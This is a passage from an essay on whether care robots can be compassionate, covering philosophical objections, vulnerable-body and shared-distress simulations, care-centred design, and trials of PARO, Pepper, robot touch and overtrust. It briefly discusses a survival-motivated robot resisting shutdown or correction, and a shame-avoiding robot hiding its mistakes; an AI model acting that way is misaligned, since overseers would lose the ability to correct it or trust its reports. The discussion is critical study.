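2. Doing something for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or the ability to see that a fact counts in favour of an action.
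3. The robot has none of these.
4. Therefore, nothing it does is compassionate.

One reply is that her suffering does explain what the robot does, since it wouldn't have put the tablet away if she hadn't been crying. But smoke explains what a smoke alarm does in the same way, so this isn't enough. A robot with a planner model might do more: represent her distress, predict what would relieve it and put that ahead of the evening's medicine. Under Dennett's intentional stance, it would then make sense to say that the robot acted because she was suffering. Purves and his colleagues would probably want real beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about whether those require consciousness. If they do, their argument depends on the same premise as Véliz's.

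Part of the question can be investigated without settling that. Suppose the robot described earlier, which earns a point for every minute of conversation, has learned that comforting the woman keeps her talking. An engineer could test whether it is responding to her distress or to the reward by observing what it does when she would feel better alone. If it keeps talking, it was responding to the reward. The woman could test the nephew in a similar way by telling him she had already left the flat to a charity.

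### Whether the helper needs something to lose

*The compassion illusion*, a 2025 article, describes artificial empathy as reproducing "emotion without vulnerability and care without accountability". When the daughter sits up all night with her mother, she loses sleep that she needs for work, while the robot loses only some battery charge. The mother may value her daughter's visit more because of that lost sleep.

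Sacrifice seems to be evidence of compassion, though, rather than part of it. A retired nurse with free evenings and endless patience might comfort the woman while giving up almost nothing, and she would be no less compassionate than the daughter. But even she knows what it is like to be hurt. It is more plausible that someone who could never be harmed wouldn't really understand harm, which is why some researchers want to build robots that can be harmed.

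### The deception objection

In 2006, Robert and Linda Sparrow described a future care home in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. They called it a dystopia, even if the residents are happy. Their argument, as Meacham and Studley quote it, can be put in premises:

1. People feel loved or cared for by a robot because they believe that it cares about them.
2. This belief is false.
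3. Therefore, the benefit of feeling cared for rests on a delusion.

The argument that such care is bad also needs the premise that people are worse off, or that someone has wronged them, when their comfort depends on a delusion. Many people would accept this premise in the nephew's case. The Sparrows also count unconscious reactions as mistaken beliefs, so telling people that the robot is a machine may not solve the problem.

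The first premise is too general, because some benefits of robot care depend on knowing the truth about the robot. Graves and Compson cite research by Aronsson in which some elderly patients in Japan preferred robot care because they didn't feel they had to give anything in return. Someone embarrassed about needing help in the bathroom might prefer a machine for the same reason. These people benefit because they correctly believe that the robot expects nothing of them.

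Meacham and Studley reply that human carers pretend too. Nurses hide their own reactions and put on a soothing voice to calm a frightened child, and the strain of doing this contributes to burnout. This is true, but a robot that says "I'm so worried about you" misleads the patient about what kind of thing it is, while a nurse's forced smile usually misleads the patient only about how the nurse feels that day.

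The woman's memory loss makes this more difficult. She may know at breakfast that the robot is a machine and no longer be sure of it in the evening, so explaining it once, on the day of delivery, isn't enough. It would be more reliable for the robot never to say anything untrue about itself. It could say "I can stay here, and I can ring your daughter", but not "I know how you feel". She might still react to its quiet voice as if it cared, but its makers wouldn't have told her that it did.

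Robert Sparrow argued in 2016 that even people who chose robot carers and felt happier with them would be worse off, because they would lack respect and valued social relationships. This follows if those things are good for people whether or not they want them, which a hedonist would deny. Graves and Compson share his view that purely robotic eldercare would be dystopian, but they think some robotic care is inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible.

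### Caring through movement

Meacham and Studley's more radical reply is that there may be no deception, because care doesn't depend on inner states in the first place. They argue as follows:

1. Nobody has direct access to another person's inner states.
2. People still have caring relationships with each other, and with some animals.
3. Therefore, the lack of access to a robot's inner states doesn't rule out a caring relationship with it, provided it can make the right movements.

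Meacham and Studley quote the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's description of facing an angry man. The man's anger unfolds in his voice, his gestures and the space between the two people, rather than being hidden behind his body. Meacham and Studley think care arises between people in a similar way. In their view, an "environment of care" needs movements that show attention to someone's vulnerability and an appropriate response to it. The person also needs a reasonable expectation that the attention and response will continue.

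The argument shows that people can't check each other's feelings directly, but it doesn't follow that the feelings don't matter. A patient can't see her surgeon's training either, but it matters a great deal, and she relies on indirect evidence of it. People have much better indirect evidence about each other's feelings than about a robot's, because they have similar bodies and lives. Meacham and Studley also acknowledge in a later chapter, *Could a Robot Care?* (2017), that people's interactions with robots aren't neurologically equivalent to those with other people and seem to differ in intensity.

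Their more modest conclusion, that a robot can help create a caring environment, is convincing. If the robot slows its arm when the woman flinches and lets go of the glass only when her grip is steady, her home is a kinder place. But many commercial products would not meet the condition about continuity. The manufacturer could go bankrupt, or a software update could change how the robot responds when she cries.

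### Compassion as a disposition to relieve suffering

Graves and Compson's case for compassionate machines starts from the fifth element. If compassion is basically a disposition to recognise and relieve suffering, and a machine can have that disposition, then a machine can be compassionate in this sense.

Graves and Compson use Buddhist philosophy to challenge the common Western assumption that real compassion requires some essence or soul that a machine must lack. In Buddhism, a person has no fixed self, only a combination of five constantly changing processes that people experience as a self: the body, feelings of liking or disliking, perception, volition and consciousness. Graves and Compson see some progress towards machine versions of the first four, such as robots for the body and computer vision for perception. They concede that machines still lack the sense of being an experiencing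 subject.

That concession doesn't answer Véliz's objection, because her argument depends on experience, not on a soul. The Buddhist account suggests that the gap needn't be permanent. But nobody knows how to give a machine experience, and giving it counterparts of the other four processes might not help.

The functional definition of compassion is still useful to an engineer. A robot whose main aim is to get a patient to take her tablets will treat her crying as an obstacle, while one whose main aim is to relieve suffering will treat it as the most important thing to respond to. This difference would matter to the patient even if neither robot felt anything.

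### Learning moral emotions

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, suggest that robots could learn a concern for suffering somewhat as children do, instead of having it programmed in. The robot would start with values based on the state of its own body, then develop moral ones by interacting with people and observing how they treat each other. It would also need to understand who caused what, predict the consequences of actions and infer people's goals.

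In the basic example, a robot sees one person hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot should connect the blow with the pain, hold the attacker responsible, feel something like anger or compassion, and step in.

They represent emotions with four numbers. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief when the bad thing doesn't. How pleasant the robot's state is overall can then be written as:

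valence = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Suppose the robot has learned that the woman sometimes takes her tablet on the second offer but more often starts to cry. When it considers a second offer, its hope is 0.3 and its fear is 0.7, so the valence is −0.4 and it holds back, even though nobody wrote a rule against offering twice. If she stays calm, relief replaces the fear.

Calling one of these numbers "fear" doesn't mean that the robot is afraid, since a spreadsheet could do the same subtraction. The model also includes social emotions such as shame, which Balkenius and colleagues treat as the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn. A robot that had learned to avoid shame might try not to make the woman cry, but it might also learn to hide that it had. Balkenius and colleagues hope that these abilities will be the basis for robots with compassion. To be compassionate, the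 robot would have to care about her distress itself and not only about who might blame it.

### Robots with a vulnerable body

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) go further and propose giving robots a body that can be damaged. They start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as their temperature within the range they need to survive. They think that feelings in animals are the mental side of this process and let an animal sense how well its body is doing. In the mid-twentieth century, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby had already built a self-regulating machine, the homeostat, which adjusted itself to stay stable when disturbed. Man and Damasio add soft materials full of sensors, so that the robot could detect a cut in its skin, for example, and have a reason to repair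 it.

A robot that protects itself could be dangerous to others, but Man and Damasio think empathy would prevent this. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives their two rules for robots as "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". The designer has to add the second rule because it doesn't follow from the first.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, argue that robots need this kind of vulnerability to be safe. They say a machine that recognises emotions and responds as expected, but feels nothing, is like a sociopath. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio says an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

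The comparison is imperfect because human sociopaths also have selfish desires, while a robot without feelings may have no interests of its own to put ahead of the woman's. Giving it a strong interest in its own survival but too little concern for others could make it more like a sociopath.

### From self-preservation to concern for others

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, explain how concern for others might grow out of vulnerability:

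1. The world can damage the robot's sensors, motors and software, and some damage is irreversible.
2. To keep going for as long as possible, the robot tries to keep many future options open. The researchers call its influence over the future "empowerment".
3. Other people and machines can increase or reduce its options, so it learns to understand them.
4. Cooperation often gives everyone more options, which gives the robot a reason to protect others' ability to act.
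5. The robot comes to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself, and looks after them accordingly.

The fourth step works best between partners who need each other. The woman can't repair the robot, and on a bad evening she may not be able to do much for it. Dependent people most need compassion, but a robot that helps others for the sake of its own future has the least reason to help them. The fifth step might make up for this, but the woman's memory loss could also make her a less predictable partner.

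Yoshida and Man, one of whom co-wrote the original proposal, ran simulations that support this objection (*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, 2025). The simulations were based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food. At each step it can eat or pass the food to a partner that has no other way to get any. Both need energy, and an agent that goes a step without food has a 10 per cent chance of dropping from high energy to low.

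The agent tries to reduce its "drive", a measure of how far its body is from where it should be. In this simulation, high energy gives a drive of about 0.05 and low energy about 3. For agents that share distress, Yoshida and Man used this formula:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Suppose the possessor has high energy and the partner has low energy. Looking only one step ahead, the possessor's choices come to:

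| | Drive after eating | Expected drive after passing the food |
|---|---|---|
| Own state only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Partner's state included | 1.55 | 0.37 |

An agent that considers only itself should eat the food, because passing it puts its own energy at risk. If half of the partner's drive counts as its own, it does better to pass the food. The trained agents behaved this way. Those that could observe the partner's hunger but didn't share it let the partner starve, as did agents that neither observed nor shared it.

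In a harder version, the possessor had to carry the food along a corridor and work out the partner's state from its expressions. It learned how its own expressions matched its own states, then assumed that the partner worked the same way. Over 20 runs, pairs survived for an average of about 350 steps when the possessor only estimated the partner's state, about 2,150 when it shared that state, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it did both. The robot in the flat couldn't use this method as it stands, because it doesn't cry and has no expressions of its own to compare with the woman's.

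Agents that shared the partner's state without observing it passed food all the time, whether or not the partner was hungry. An agent therefore needs to perceive distress as well as share it, or its help becomes indiscriminate. In the flat, a robot without that perception might keep bringing tea to a woman who wants to be left alone.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) tested the same idea with a simpler agent whose every step can be inspected. In one task, the agent started with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. Without shared distress, the agent ate the food and they finished at 0.79 and 0.19. When its partner's distress counted almost fully as its own, it gave the food away and they finished at 0.54 and 0.44. The agent switched from eating to giving when the weight on its partner's distress reached about 0.91. It stopped helping if Sanyal cut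 the connection or fed in the wrong partner's energy level.

Sharing distress didn't always lead to a rescue. In a second task, the agent had to fetch the food and carry it along a corridor to its partner. It delivered the food at every weight Sanyal tried from 0.25 up when staying alive and moving took little energy, but none of the weights was enough to save the partner when they took more. He says his results are not evidence of empathy or consciousness. He also acknowledges that, with the weight at zero, knowing about the partner could not affect the agent's choices. The simulations therefore don't prove that a machine has to share distress to help, and a programmer could simply instruct it to help.

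This raises the question of what the vulnerable body contributes. In both simulations, the helping came from a number the researchers chose. An engineer could also give the woman's distress a weight in a robot that has no drive to protect itself. Adding that drive means the robot's needs can compete with hers. If its need to recharge rates 0.6 and her distress rates 0.8, a weight of 0.5 lowers her distress rating to 0.4, so the robot leaves her crying and goes to its charger. Her distress comes first only if the weight is above 0.75.

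Christov-Moore and colleagues would answer that a robot with its own experience of damage should cope better with situations nobody planned for, because it would understand what harm is. That may be right, but the evidence so far comes from very simple simulated worlds. They cite one in which an agent, without being told to help, gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a "pet" could move more. Even there, the pet's states had to be included in what the agent took into account.

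They also admit that a robot motivated to survive might resist attempts to switch it off or correct it. The robot in the off-switch game had only one goal, which was to do what was best for the person. Adding the goal of survival gives a robot a separate reason to disable the switch.

If the plan succeeded completely, it would create a different ethical problem. *Artificial consciousness* describes work by Minoru Asada, who built a model of the nervous system's response to pain into a robot as a step towards empathy. Nobody claims that this robot is in pain. But a robot that really felt the woman's distress would suffer, and people would have built it to suffer so that it could be better company. The same article reports a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 for this reason.

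### What the robot is doing beside the crying woman

On Véliz's view, the robot that puts the tablet away and stays nearby is a well-designed appliance. The woman may be better off with it, but it has no concern for her, and people remain responsible for how it treats her. If Purves and his colleagues are right, even perfectly chosen words wouldn't be a compassionate act, because the robot has no reasons for choosing them.

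Whether the Sparrows would object depends on why she calms down. If she does so because the room is quiet and nobody is pressing her to take a tablet, they have little to object to. They would object if she believes that the robot feels sorry for her. On Coeckelbergh's account, it matters who else could have been there and whether they stayed away because of the robot.

Meacham and Studley could say that there is care in the room, as long as the robot responds to her and she can expect it to do so again tomorrow. For Graves and Compson, it matters whether the aim of relieving her suffering guides the robot. They could call it compassionate in a functional sense if it accepts a missed dose, when that is safe, because pressing her would make her more miserable. Balkenius and colleagues would consider how the robot came to hold back, and would be more impressed if it had learned to do so from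 earlier evenings with her.

For Damasio and his co-authors, today's robots lack the essential part of compassion, because nothing gets worse for a robot when someone cries. A robot that shared the person's distress would have a motive to help, but it could also reduce its own distress by leaving the room and closing the door. It would therefore need the fourth element after all, the ability to stay with someone whose suffering is unpleasant to be near.

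These writers would largely agree about what the robot should do in the next ten minutes, but they would differ more about what it should say if she asks, "Do you care about me?" Meacham and Studley would be satisfied with a plain yes, but the Sparrows would not, and a plain no might be cruel. The robot could answer, "I'm a machine, so I don't worry about you the way your daughter does. But I'm here to help you, and I can ring her now if you like." Even Véliz could accept that answer, provided the robot then makes the call.

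## Designing caring behaviour, and what trials with people found

Engineers can decide how a robot should treat someone who is crying without first settling whether it can feel compassion. They have to decide which parts of her care the robot takes over, and how it speaks, moves and touches her. Then they need a way to tell whether she is better off.

### Designing around a care practice

*Designing Robots for Care* (2012), by the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, proposes a method for deciding what a care robot should do. It adapts value-sensitive design, in which designers consider throughout their work which values a technology promotes or undermines. Critics had objected that this approach gives no basis for choosing the values. Van Wynsberghe takes them from Tronto's care ethics: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

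Her later paper *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016) sets out six steps:

1. Observe how people carry out the task without the robot.
2. Describe who does what, and how each of the four qualities shows in their actions.
3. Describe what the robot looks like and can do.
4. Describe the same task with the robot involved.
5. Compare the two descriptions.
6. Recommend changes to the design, to how people use the robot, or to policy.

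In the slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe applies the method to moving a nursing-home resident from bed to chair. With an ordinary mechanical lift, a nurse raises and lowers the resident by remote control. RI-MAN, a robot from the Riken institute in Japan, lifts people autonomously. HAL, an exoskeleton made by Cyberdyne, bears some of the weight while a nurse does the lifting. The table shows who or what supplies each quality.

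| Quality | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Nurse, who may be watching the remote control | Robot | Nurse and resident |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift | Robot | Nurse and exoskeleton |
| Competence | Lift, for the physical part only | Robot | Nurse and exoskeleton |
| Responsiveness | Nurse | Robot | Nurse and resident |

Van Wynsberghe considers HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes because the nurse and the resident stay in contact. With RI-MAN, the resident learns to trust the robot and may then trust the nurse less. Van Wynsberghe points out that patients come to trust a nurse during tasks like bathing, and that this trust makes them more honest about their symptoms and more willing to take medicine. A robot that took over every bath and lift might therefore make it harder for a nurse to persuade a resident to take medicine. She offers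 no measurements of this effect, but it is a good reason to consider how a robot affects the rest of a resident's care as well as the task it performs.

The verdict depends on the setting. An 82-year-old living alone has no nurse to wear an exoskeleton at eight in the evening, and van Wynsberghe suggests that RI-MAN could suit a home. It also depends on describing current practice accurately. Van Wynsberghe describes the mechanical lift as leaving no chance for eye contact, but carers who use one often talk to the resident throughout and guide her with their hands, and the resident helps by cooperating. If so, replacing the carer removes more than the slides suggest.

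Van Wynsberghe's method applies only if the task meets someone's need and that person takes part intentionally, for instance by indicating that they have had enough to eat. A cow that walks to a milking robot meets the second condition, but an infant or someone in a coma doesn't. Van Wynsberghe stresses that such people still deserve care. Even so, the method seems to leave out some people with advanced dementia, who are among the most likely to need a care robot.

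*From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed the method. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis, Landuyt (2026) then tried it at a robotics company developing software to steer a wheeled robot around people. In 19 interviews, engineers and caregivers interpreted the same care values differently. The method also skipped the stage at which engineers write the software, where they make ethical choices such as how much delay to accept so that the robot keeps a polite distance.

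Landuyt then asked 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, to compare versions of the robot's behaviour. They judged identical behaviour differently depending on the care setting. One thesis at one company can't show that the method produces better care, but this result suggests that a manufacturer can't choose one "caring" behaviour at the factory and use it everywhere.

### How artificial empathy works

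Care-centred design helps to decide what role a robot should have, but its engineers still have to program its responses. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, review more than three decades of work on artificial empathy in robots and animated characters. Most of the systems that follow a psychological theory use some version of this sequence:

1. Detect signs of the person's state through cameras, microphones or touch sensors.
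2. Appraise the situation, which means working out what it means for the person's goals.
3. Choose a response.
4. Express it through the face, voice, posture, words or some practical action.

The simplest systems skip the appraisal and match the person's expression, as people do when they wince at someone else's injury. A robot that did this with the woman in the flat would look sad whenever she cried. With appraisal, it could respond to the cause. If she is crying because the robot keeps offering the tablet, it should stop. If she is crying about her husband, it might stay nearby and keep quiet. Since the robot can't reliably distinguish these causes using a camera, it should start with a response that suits both, such as putting the tablet away.

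A robot's facial expressions and tone of voice can matter as much as its words. The Sensitive Artificial Listener was an early animated character that reacted to people's speech and expressions as they talked. People preferred the version with a full range of expressions to one with a flat voice and face, found it more engaging and thought its behaviour more appropriate. In tests of a later character, M-Path, facial expressions alone conveyed that it shared the person's feelings, and adding words made no significant difference.

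The response also has to suit the situation. MAX, an animated character, played a game against people and cheered when they won, which they found odd in an opponent. But a version without emotions irritated them more, and their negative feelings eased when MAX made a calming gesture after they became frustrated.

Some researchers have tried to build robots that learn how to react. Cynthia Breazeal's group taught a robot called Leonardo to associate a Cookie Monster toy with bad outcomes and a Big Bird toy with good ones, partly through people's tone of voice. Lim and a colleague built a robot that linked its own physical states, such as a low battery, with the praise, comfort and scolding it received. Such a robot could learn a household's habits, including a habit of scolding people for crying.

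Many recent systems use a large language model, which generates a reply directly from the person's words, without a separate appraisal that engineers can inspect. Lim and Yalçin find that these models produce convincing empathic language but give designers less control than older systems did. Processing delays and hardware limits also still make it difficult for a robot to speak, move and make the right facial expression at the right moment. Its words may not seem kind if they come four seconds late, while its arm is still holding out a pill.

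### Compassion in writing

Language models do very well at seeming compassionate when people judge only the text. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read descriptions of personal experiences and compared replies written by an AI and by people. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders and even when participants knew which replies came from the AI.

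Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found that who people think wrote a reply still affects how they respond to it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies. Those who were told that a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Participants gave the replies less credit if they suspected that the human had used AI to help.

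These results are compatible because the first group of experiments compared different texts, while the second mostly compared different labels on AI-written text. A reply can lose some of its value when people learn that an AI wrote it and still seem more compassionate than what a tired human would have written.

The label had the most effect on replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. This is another reason for the robot in the flat to offer practical help, such as a call to the daughter, rather than claim to know how the woman feels.

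A robot using the same model might not get the same ratings. Participants in the first set of experiments were calmly judging replies to someone else on a screen. The woman in the kitchen is upset, may not follow a well-written paragraph, and has a machine with two arms standing next to her. Compassion ratings measure how much people like the way a reply sounds, so a high rating doesn't show that the woman would stop crying sooner or feel less alone the next day.

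### When a robot touches someone

A robot with a body can also pat someone's arm. Chen, King and colleagues tested how people react when a robot touches them for different apparent reasons. They first presented the study in 2011 and published an expanded account, *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, in 2013.

The researchers had 56 students lie one at a time in a hospital bed in a laboratory. The students were told that the robot, Cody, would mimic nursing duties, but not that it would touch them. Cody lowered a flat, towelling-covered hand onto the student's forearm, wiped to one side and back for about seven seconds, and withdrew. It pressed with an average force of 2.4 newtons, roughly the weight of a 250-gram object.

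Cody made the same movement for every student, but it told half of them that it was cleaning their arm and told the others, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Within each group, it spoke to half the students before the touch and to the rest afterwards.

Of the 28 students in the comfort group, 10 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning group. Students in the cleaning group also enjoyed the touch more and considered it more necessary. Still, all 56 let Cody touch them a second time.

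The comforting words made little difference to the students' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in the comfort group rated "I felt reassured" 3.5 on average, and students in the cleaning group rated it 3.6. For "The robot cares about me", the averages were 2.9 and 3.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results show no sign that telling people everything will be all right makes a robot seem more caring.

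Chen and colleagues conclude that the purpose people attribute to a robot's touch affects how they respond. This seems right, but the two groups' experiences differed in other ways too. Cody told the cleaning group what it was doing to their arm, but didn't mention touch to the comfort group. Wiping someone's arm with a towel is also a normal way to clean it but an odd way to comfort them. Some students may have disliked the gesture because it was unexplained or clumsy, rather than because a robot was comforting them.

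Chen and colleagues also expected students to react better if Cody spoke before touching them, but the students it spoke to first felt more agitated and were more inclined to wish it hadn't touched them. The researchers suggest that the robot's voice may have startled these students, and that the slow approach of its arm was already a warning.

Cody didn't ask the students before touching them. It announced what it would do and did it, and in the comfort group the supposed warning didn't mention the touch at all. The result therefore doesn't justify touching people without asking, even though it seems to contradict Torras, who holds in *Ethics of Social Robotics* that robots should inform and consult people before touching them, so that people don't feel treated as objects. It does suggest choosing the robot's voice and timing carefully. The robot in the flat could ask by holding out a hand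 and letting the woman take it.

People don't always dislike a robot's touch when it has no practical purpose. Neuroscience News' *A Touch From a Conversing Robot Is Linked to Positive Emotional State* describes an experiment in which 48 students talked with a Nao robot in a counselling session. The robot patted some of them on the hand. Most of those students smiled or laughed, and none pulled away. They were also more likely than the others to do what the robot asked. This is awkward for a care robot, because a pat that comforts a patient could also help persuade her to take a tablet.

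Nearly all the participants in these two experiments were probably healthy. Those in Chen and colleagues' experiment were aged 18 to 29, and most were engineering students. Someone who needs help washing every day might be more used to being touched, or more tired of it.

### The robotic seal

The best evidence from people who need care concerns PARO, a much simpler robot from Japan. It looks like a furry baby seal, and it moves its head, tail and flippers and makes seal noises when people stroke or talk to it. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, according to AMDA's *Robotic Baby Seal May Help Behavioral Management for Patients with Dementia* (2017).

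In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned whole facilities, so that residents in the same building all got the same treatment. One group received PARO, another received PARO with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest received their usual care. In the PARO sessions, each resident spent 15 minutes alone with it, three times a week for 10 weeks, according to Noldus' *Robots helping people with dementia*.

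The switched-off seal in this trial has the same fur, face and weight as the working PARO, so any advantage of the working one should come from its movement and sound. Residents talked to and looked at the working PARO more than the switched-off one. Compared with usual care, PARO also increased their pleasure and reduced the agitation that researchers observed on video. But it was no better than the switched-off seal at improving mood or reducing agitation.

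The two measures of agitation also gave different results, with a standard questionnaire showing no difference between the groups. The videos could pick up a change while a resident was holding the seal, whereas the questionnaire covered her behaviour over a longer period. PARO may therefore have calmed people briefly without making them calmer overall. A pleasant quarter of an hour is worth something to someone with dementia, but a soft toy may provide much of the same benefit at a far lower price.

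*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which residents with milder agitation and cognitive impairment gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended it only for people with low or moderate agitation. The residents who are hardest to calm appear to gain the least, though care homes may be most tempted to use PARO with them.

*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarises a small New Zealand trial in which 17 people had hour-long sessions with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks, while another 17 did activities such as crafts, films and bingo. Loneliness and depression decreased slightly with PARO, though loneliness scores depend on people being able to report how they feel. Staff ratings of quality of life showed no main effect. People also touched PARO and talked to it more than they did with the home's dog,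 which shows that PARO held their attention but not that it was good company.

In a more recent trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, 85 people with dementia in six group homes used PARO without a health professional for a month, either once or three times a week. Caregivers reported 3.29 points less burden in the group that used it three times a week (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Residents' symptoms were 1.98 points less severe in that group, but the interval ran from a 4.10-point improvement to a 0.15-point worsening.

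The researchers attribute the uncertain result for symptoms to too few participants. They may be right, but a bigger trial could also find a smaller effect. With only six homes, a change of manager in one of them could noticeably affect the result. Everyone had PARO, so the trial can't show whether three sessions with a robot are better than three with a toy or a visitor.

### Robots that talk

The CARESSES project gave Pepper, a humanoid robot about the height of a child, software that adapted its conversation to a person's culture. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested it in care homes in England and Japan. Residents used either the fully adapted Pepper or a more limited version for up to 18 hours over two weeks, or continued with their usual care.

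Residents with the adapted robot had a statistically significant improvement in emotional wellbeing relative to residents receiving usual care. The difference was still significant when the researchers combined the residents who had used either version. Loneliness fell slightly with both versions, but not significantly, and physical health didn't change.

Only 33 residents completed the trial, so each group was very small. The significant differences were in comparison with usual care, so they could come from having any robot, or from two weeks of extra attention and something new to talk about. The trial doesn't show that cultural adaptation helped. Adaptation still seems sensible, since a robot might otherwise greet people in a way they consider rude.

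Robots that do more than talk are mostly at an earlier stage. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed 93 AI systems for monitoring and supporting people's health, often at home. Only 16 had a robot body. Nine of these could prepare, start or carry out some care action, compared with 13 of the 77 systems without one. But none of the 16 had reached sustained use in care. The four systems that had were all software that monitored people or advised staff and left any action to people.

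One of the robotic prototypes detects that a patient is about to get out of bed, sends a mobile robot to talk to her, and uses a robot arm to hand her things so that she doesn't have to get up. This is close to what the woman in the flat might need at night. The detection, the conversation and the arm all have to work at once. If the prototype misreads a movement, it may start a conversation with a patient who was only turning over.

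The review covers robots within a wider care system, so it doesn't rule out sales to consumers. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people, is already in commercial and public-sector use. It starts conversations, gives reminders and encourages healthy habits, but it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Some users find it intrusive when it speaks first. Ragusa and colleagues think it has been easier to deploy partly because it leaves clinical decisions to others. The robot in the flat, which handles a pill box, couldn't avoid those decisions so easily.

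### Whether robots give staff more time

Supporters often hope that robots will take over physical and repetitive work and leave staff more time for people. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* describes this hope and the public money Germany has spent on testing such robots. Whether staff gain that time depends on how much work they have to do to keep the robots running.

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes the months he spent in a Japanese nursing home that was trying out robots. Staff soon stopped using a lifting robot called Hug because wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with residents. They had to monitor PARO after one resident repeatedly tried to remove its fur and another became so attached to it that she wouldn't go to bed without it. When Pepper led exercise sessions, a carer stood beside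 it and copied its movements so the residents would join in.

In this home, the robots gave staff extra work, such as charging, cleaning, moving and explaining them, which took some of their time away from residents. It was only one home, and the robots are now old. A robot that could walk between rooms by itself would avoid Hug's main problem, though someone would still have to clean it and reassure a resident who found it frightening.

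Data from many homes are more favourable. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed Japanese nursing homes over time and found that those adopting robots tended to employ more care workers and keep them longer. Staff also shifted towards tasks that need a human touch. The link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, such as sensors that detect when a resident leaves bed. These robots need far less attention from staff than a humanoid does.

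Homes that buy robots may be better managed or better funded, so the robots may not be the cause. But the study is evidence against the claim that robots always add to staff workload. Both accounts can be true if background sensors save work and machines that interact with residents create it.

Caregiver burden scores, like those in the more recent PARO trial, can't show whether a robot saves carers time, because carers may feel less strained without having more time. A better trial would record how many minutes staff spend on the robot, including repairs and false alarms, how many minutes it saves them, and whether the home gives the saved time to residents or employs fewer carers.

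## Trust in a robot that acts on its guesses

The woman in the flat can't check everything the robot does, so her safety depends partly on how much she trusts it. Suppose it offers her a pill at ten in the evening because it failed to record the one she took at eight. She may take a double dose if she assumes the robot is right. But if she stopped believing it weeks ago, she may also ignore a correct reminder about her heart medicine.

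Calibrated trust means relying on a machine about as much as its reliability deserves. Relying on it too much is called overtrust, and too little is undertrust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration as a continuous process in which people adjust their trust as they watch the robot perform. The right level of trust also differs between tasks, because a robot might fetch the correct cup 99 times in 100 and still be bad at telling whether someone is sad.

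### Following a faulty robot

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from an experiment with a simulated fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others, the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

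When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by. They all followed it, however badly it had performed before, unless it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Some obeyed even when it directed them towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

Following the robot wasn't always absurd, since it usually pointed to an exit and a machine labelled as an emergency guide might have data on where the fire was. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how frightened people trust a robot in an unfamiliar building than of how someone would trust one in her own kitchen.

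Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested overtrust in a home in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*. Their follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), describes the experiment. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot. In one condition the robot worked properly. In the other it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. In both conditions, the robot then asked each visitor to do four odd things: throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it supplied.

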